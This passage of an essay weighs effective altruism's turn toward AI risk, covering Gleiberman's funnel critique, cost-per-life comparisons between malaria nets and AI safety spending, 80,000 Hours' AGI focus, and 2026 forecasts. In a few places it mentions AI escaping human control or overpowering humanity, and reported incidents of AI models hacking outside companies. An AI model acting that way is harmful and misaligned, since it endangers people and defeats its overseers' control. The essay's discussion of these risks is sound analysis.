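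Some of her quotations are damaging. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can advised that the careers group that became 80,000 Hours should talk about lives saved in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only for bringing people to "the actual plot". Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities, like him, agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

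Gleiberman also cites the tower essay once, as an example of leading figures telling critics that effective altruism just means wanting to help others as much as possible. Later in the same paragraph, she accuses the movement of a motte-and-bailey, in which it advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, then returns to the bold one. She doesn't discuss the tower itself or the argument that the floors are separable.

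Her evidence is stronger on what some leaders wanted than on what the movement was. She sought out posts by leaders and posts that moderators recommended, and she doesn't count how many texts supported or contradicted her reading. She also treats effective altruism as essentially whatever its founders and leaders say it is, and puts many of the people who care most about poverty in a separate "grassroots" category, partly outside the movement. By defining the movement this way, she partly assumes her conclusion that the real movement is about AI.

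The funnel has an innocent explanation too. People who arrive caring about malaria and leave caring about AI may have been persuaded by an argument. One member Gleiberman quotes said it took several years to be convinced and that they "never felt duped". Others did feel tricked, and later guides told organisers to mention AI early so that nobody would suspect a bait and switch. The agenda was also easy to discover, because 80,000 Hours had publicly ranked AI among the top problems since 2016. Gleiberman herself describes it as "hidden in plain sight", and she doesn't doubt that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good.

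Even if she is right about all of it, a net bought by a donor whom Yudkowsky regarded as a potential recruit still keeps mosquitoes off a child, so the case for the lower floors is unaffected. But anyone thinking of giving the movement their time, contacts or good name should worry, because those can end up supporting causes they reject.

### Would they be happy if you stopped there?

Chappell has answered the motte-and-bailey charge, although he was replying to critics on Twitter and doesn't mention Gleiberman's study or Alexander's essay. In the original metaphor, the motte is a dank tower that nobody wants to live in, and its owners retreat to it only under attack. Chappell says he wants people to accept the modest claim. He proposes asking whether the proponent would be content if you accepted only that claim, and whether their recommendations depend on the bold one.

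Chappell thinks effective altruism passes on both counts. He regards its core ideas as widely neglected, so he would be pleased if more people simply accepted beneficentrism, his moderate alternative to utilitarianism. You can also prefer a better charity to a worse one and still favour your own children. He thinks critics are the ones who swap the claims, by treating a moderate request as full utilitarianism and then attacking that.

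The tests are good, but the bold claim Chappell has in mind is utilitarianism, while Gleiberman's is the priority of AI and the far future, so passing the tests for one doesn't mean passing them for the other. Whether the proponent would be content with the modest claim depends on the proponent. Chappell would be, and judging by the ending of the 2022 essay, so would Alexander. Yudkowsky in 2013 plainly wouldn't have been, and neither would Oliver Habryka, who helped run a fund for long-term causes and whom Gleiberman quotes from 2021. Habryka's main reason for not dropping nearly everything else was that it would break implicit promises to the outside world.

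The movement's recommendations also rest on different assumptions. Advice to buy bed nets doesn't depend on any claim about AI, while advice to become an AI safety researcher depends on several further premises. There's nothing dishonest about relying on those premises as long as people defend them when challenged, but it would be a trick to answer a question about AI grants by saying that surely everyone wants to do good.

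### The 200,000 lives

Alexander came close to this in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), published the day before his reply to deBoer. The movement's reputation was terrible. Its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been running a fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. More recently, board members linked to effective altruism had helped fire the head of OpenAI, and the board had then backed down. Alexander responded by listing the movement's achievements, starting with about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. He put the current rate at around 50,000 a year, more than the number of Americans who die annually from gun violence, AIDS and melanoma combined. He thought the scandals were minor by comparison.

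Alexander also denies that global health is a distraction from the movement's real interests. If it were, he says, you should be doubly amazed that the movement saved so many people as a sideline. Movements are coalitions, in his view. The Democratic Party favours both gun control and abortion rights, and neither policy is a ruse to sell the other. He thinks the same few people care about tropical diseases and human extinction because they choose causes by analysis instead of following the news.

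The forecaster Eli Lifland objected, in a comment beneath a link to Alexander's post on the EA Forum, that many of the movement's leaders think AI is the most important cause and that the calculation looks very different from their point of view. If you count only people alive now, saving 200,000 of them equals reducing the risk of human extinction by about 0.0025 percentage points (0.0025% of eight billion is 200,000). The attempt to remove OpenAI's chief could easily have changed the risk by more than that, and Lifland didn't know in which direction. He also noted that some of the AI achievements Alexander listed, such as helping to found the AI company Anthropic, were controversial among people who work on AI safety.

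Lifland cited a 2019 survey to show what leaders believed. They wanted 54% of resources to go to long-term causes and 24% to short-term ones, and they gave AI 31%, more than any other single cause. In a 2023 survey of 30 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, 23 called extinction risk from AI a top priority.

Another forum user, Ben West, replied that Alexander was arguing from his audience's premises and that this was fair. Lifland mostly agreed, but he was uneasy about a defence whose central step many of the movement's most influential people might reject. He suggested that the title should have said whose perspective the post was written from. He later added that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which dealt with part of the criticism.

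It would be unfair to call Alexander's post a front. He lists the AI work prominently, says he believes there is a serious risk of extinction, and asks readers not to conclude that the poverty work makes up for the AI work. But Lifland's objection still holds against the main argument. If the bed nets should be judged on their own merits even when the AI work fails, their success can't vindicate the AI work. If helping to found an AI company was a bad enough mistake, the movement could have done more harm than good overall, despite the lives it saved from malaria. Lifland thought the movement had probably done good, but wasn't sure.

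### Where the members and the careers advice have gone

More recent figures show that the movement's members are divided fairly evenly. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses. AI risks and global health tied for the highest average rating, with 35% calling AI a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health. In 2015 global health had been clearly ahead. Smaller causes still have support too. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), at least half of respondents thought each cause on the list deserved significant resources.

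The split by engagement looks much more like Gleiberman's funnel. The survey asked people how they would divide the movement's resources:

| Average share of resources for | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help humans | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Even so, the most engaged members would give nearly a third of the money to people alive today, which is a large share if helping them is only a pretext. A single survey cannot show whether involvement changes people's minds or whether those who care about AI are more likely to stay. It also measures members' preferences rather than donors' spending, and the two may differ a good deal, given how much money GiveWell directs to health and poverty programmes.

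Careers advice has moved much further. 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers organisation, announced on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025 that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says that old articles will stay online and the job board will still list other work, though with a higher bar for inclusion. But the organisation will do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI, and it accepts that those areas will become more neglected as a result. Its later review of the period up to mid-2025 again describes AGI as the primary focus.

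The staff say their values haven't changed. They still want to do the most good, impartially considered, and think that most of the very best careers for this now involve AI, although they don't believe everyone should work on it. One critic replied that they were in effect declaring the analysis finished. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, answered that people and organisations have always had to pick an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That's true, but this goal depends heavily on a forecast that has already changed. The announcement mentioned AGI by 2030. Since early 2026 the organisation's page has read "within the next decade", and the staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

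80,000 Hours isn't a front, since it puts AGI in its headline. But its focus on AGI does change what Alexander's advice means in practice. In November 2023 he told readers to choose whichever cause, near-term or long-term, seemed most important after honest study, and to look at 80,000 Hours for an altruistic career. A reader who accepts the base but rejects AI risk can still choose a cause this way. For career advice, 80,000 Hours itself now points people to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

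## Does AI risk belong on the top floor?

In the tower essay, Alexander files AI catastrophe under "speculative scenarios", and his example of someone rejecting the top floor is a person who thinks AI risk is stupid. This fits badly with his EA Forum post from four months earlier, *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), which pointed out that AI might kill people who are alive today. If so, nobody needs longtermism to worry about AI risk.

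On this view, AI risk hardly depends on the other floors. You can worry about it without caring about chickens or strangers in poor countries. You don't even have to be generous, since it might kill you too.

### Alexander's April argument

Alexander took his dates from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Those figures are now out of date, but they were enough for his argument because most people who were thirty in 2022 can expect to live past 2052.

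Alexander complained that people in the movement often introduced AI risk by asking whether you value your descendants in the year 30,000 as much as yourself. Whatever the right answer, this is a roundabout way to raise a danger that could kill the listener. He wanted people to argue instead about whether there is a high chance that we will all die soon.

Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree in practice about what to do. To find a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only people alive today would be indifferent, while a longtermist would choose to remove the risk of war.

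Alexander's more realistic calculation starts from a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction. With roughly 7 billion people alive, that is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through the charities GiveWell recommends. So a donor who ignores future people should prefer malaria nets to any project that costs more than $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. Alexander doubted that longtermists were asking for that much money for so small a reduction. He said that nobody can calculate such small probabilities reliably, but that $30 million could probably achieve much more.

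Matthew Yglesias, an American political writer, reached a similar view later that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* He imagines someone studying a bed net programme who discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The discoverer would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but wouldn't have to convert them to the outlook that had led to the study of bed nets. Yglesias thinks the same is true of AI. The claim that it may soon kill everyone is highly controversial, but adding that we should try hard to prevent this doesn't make it more controversial.

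### The danger and the donation

It is one thing to say that AI risk is serious, and another to say that your next donation should go to reducing it before it goes to malaria. To accept that the danger is serious, you need to believe roughly four things:

1. Companies will probably build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. They may fail to give it the aims they intended, or to keep control of it.
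3. An AI with the wrong aims could kill or permanently overpower humanity.
4. The chance of all this happening is high enough to worry about.

These are factual claims, and the only moral assumption you need to add is that it would be bad if everyone died. The donation requires several more:

1. You should make your help go as far as it can, even if that leads somewhere strange.
2. Extra money can pay for work that lowers the risk, as opposed to leaving it unchanged or raising it.
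3. The work lowers the risk by enough per dollar to beat malaria nets.
4. A small chance of saving everyone is worth as much as the certainty of saving a correspondingly smaller number.

Plenty of people could accept everything on the first list and still buy nets. Yglesias is close to this position. He gives 10% of his newsletter's subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund and writes about AI only occasionally, because he quickly runs out of useful things to say about it. He calls the search for a single top priority "a little bit fake". That view is reasonable for a columnist, who can write about both AI and malaria, but a donor who gives $1,000 to one cause can't give the same money to the other.

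### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied to Alexander in the comments that people should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour, because the best means can change. For example, people who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals. In the same way, someone who joins the cause because AI might kill them in twenty years has no reason to stay if progress slows down, even though humanity may need their help with the next danger.

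MacAskill also worried that people who care only about the present might become enthusiastic about building AI quickly, because they might accept a modest risk for the great benefits that safe, powerful AI could bring to people now alive. Suppose that waiting fifty years would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. A longtermist should be glad to wait, but someone who counts only people now alive might well refuse, because most of today's adults would be dead before the benefits arrived.

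This is a better argument for longtermism than the one Alexander was criticising. As he said, you can recognise the danger without longtermism, but how much delay or expense you will accept to avoid it depends a good deal on whether future people count. MacAskill was content to promote both ideas and see which caught on.

### What would a billion dollars have to buy?

Eli Lifland tested Alexander's claim in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), posted ten days before the tower essay. He found it suspicious that people should work on extinction risks whether or not they care about future generations. So he estimated in several ways what it costs to save a life, counting only people alive now.

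For AI, he started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He read this as a relative reduction, assumed thirty years of spending, and used Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the total risk. Three billion dollars would then lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving 8 million lives at $375 each. Lifland put GiveWell's charities at $4,500 a life and animal welfare at the equivalent of $450.

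By Lifland's estimates, saving a life by reducing AI risk costs one-twelfth as much as saving one with malaria nets. He still called the options approximately equal, because he thought many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. His figure for preventing engineered pandemics shows how uncertain they were. He started with a published estimate that implied about $104,000 per life. The paper described that estimate as conservative, so he tried dividing it by ten or a hundred and settled on $1,000.

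At $5,000 a life, $1 billion spent on malaria saves 200,000 people, which Lifland later equated with cutting the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least as much. On the 80,000 Hours estimate, it would lower it by about 0.033 points, about 13 times that threshold. If that estimate is twenty times too optimistic, spending the money on malaria would save more people.

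Counting future people changes the calculation because extinction would also prevent all of their lives. The table shows how the target falls as extinction is given more weight than the deaths of everyone alive.

| How bad extinction is, compared with 8 billion deaths | Cut in risk that $1 billion must buy to match malaria nets |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.0025 percentage points (1 in 40,000) |
| 10 times as bad | 0.00025 points (1 in 400,000) |
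| 100 times as bad | 0.000025 points (1 in 4 million) |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.0000025 points (1 in 40 million) |

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Lifland's post, thought you would have to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one to make extinction risk the clear top priority. He considered this a moderate view that many ordinary people would share, and far short of strong longtermism. The argument of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, requires even less weight on future generations. In Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*, he says that the risks from AI are so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even if you counted only a modest number of people as affected, though he is less sure that he would work on these risks if they were very small.

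Some longtermists use multipliers far larger than those at the bottom of the table, since humanity could in principle last for millions of years. But a commenter on Alexander's April post pointed out that to last that long, humanity would have to survive AI and also reduce its other risks and keep them low. If it faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, it would last about ten more centuries on average, and the multiplier would be closer to ten than to a trillion.

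Alexander replied to Lifland as well, saying that the exercise was too rough to guide anyone and listing other awkward questions that could change the result, such as whether an AI catastrophe would also end all animal suffering. He said his own longtermism came down to a feeling that "the human race going extinct would be extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland pointed out that the April post hadn't mentioned this. The omission is significant because anyone who shares the feeling has already moved down the table.

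### Why the achievable cut is the disputed number

The answer to the moral question can lower the amount of risk a donation must remove to be worthwhile, but there is very little evidence about how much risk a given sum of money removes. One of the more favourable rows in Lifland's table puts the cost of preventing extinction risks in general at $125 to $1,250 a life. Another commenter explained that this figure came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that lives can be saved at that price.

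Todd was more worried about diminishing returns. He estimated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would save the lives of people alive today more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it cost less than $234 billion. The first point might cost only $10 billion, but the next could cost over $100 billion, and new donors fund the work that remains after others have funded the easiest. He concluded that someone who ignored future people could easily prefer malaria nets.

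Lifland replied to Todd that the study of AI risk was so undeveloped that there might be no easy early gains, and that past efforts, apart from recruiting and training researchers, might have done more harm than good. This doubt is harder to deal with than uncertainty about how much it costs to reduce the risk. If you aren't sure whether a grant raises or lowers the risk, counting a trillion future people makes the stakes larger but doesn't help you decide where to send the money.

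Yglesias made the point in practical terms. He had never seen anyone claim to have a plan that would probably prevent extinction but need another $75 million to carry it out, and he was fairly sure that such a person would get the money.

### Forecasts in late 2026

By the time Yglesias wrote, Cotra had brought her middle estimate forward from about 2050 to 2040. Some forecasters now give much earlier dates, though their estimates haven't moved steadily in one direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their group's scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%.

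The group reversed its forecast in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These reversals support MacAskill's warning about relying on forecasts, but the overall change in forecasts since 2022 has strengthened Alexander's April argument.

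The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. But METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

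METR's public measurements also show rapid gains. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

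Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so these results are a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from code to science.

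Another objection is statistical. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. This finding makes some of the early progress less impressive than it looked, but does little to discount the recent gains, which came on longer tasks.

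The writer Ramez Naam thinks the whole approach misleads people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to find the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He acknowledges some complications, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. His evidence is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 2027 but a weaker reason to doubt one of 2040, which would still be soon enough to matter to most people alive today.

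The recent record of AI predictions is a reason not to wait for the excitement to pass. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

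### How likely is the catastrophe?

Faster progress brings forward the question of whether powerful AI would kill anyone, but doesn't answer it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported a colleague who had resigned in protest and put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure it has the aims its developers intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compares his estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Their typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers'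 estimates now include 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

Nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction, so these numbers are informed opinions. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, which may raise the estimates from that field. But Hubinger's statement was also embarrassing for his own employer, so it probably wasn't a sales pitch.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, do think that companies benefit from this kind of talk. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they argue that the recent incidents in which AI models hacked outside companies were security failures, and that the phrase "runaway model" shifts the blame from a company to its product. They are right that the companies are responsible, but a company that can't contain its current models may not be able to contain stronger ones.

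If the risk from AI is 10%, $1 billion spent on reducing it would have to eliminate 1/4,000 of the risk to save as many expected lives as the same amount spent on malaria nets, counting only people alive today. The fraction rises to 1/400 if the risk is 1%, and to 1/40 if it is 0.1%. A sceptic who puts the risk below 0.0025% could reasonably refuse to fund the work even if it would eliminate the risk. For everyone else, whether the work succeeds matters more than the size of the risk.

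Shorter timelines make this harder to judge. They strengthen the case that AI threatens people now alive, but they also leave less time for a donation to work. Lifland reached the figure of $375 a life by assuming thirty years of spending, and if AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, most of that money would arrive too late. A donor who accepts Hubinger's estimate would need to find a project that can make a difference in the next few years, and would still be much less sure of its effect than of what the same money would do if spent on bed nets.
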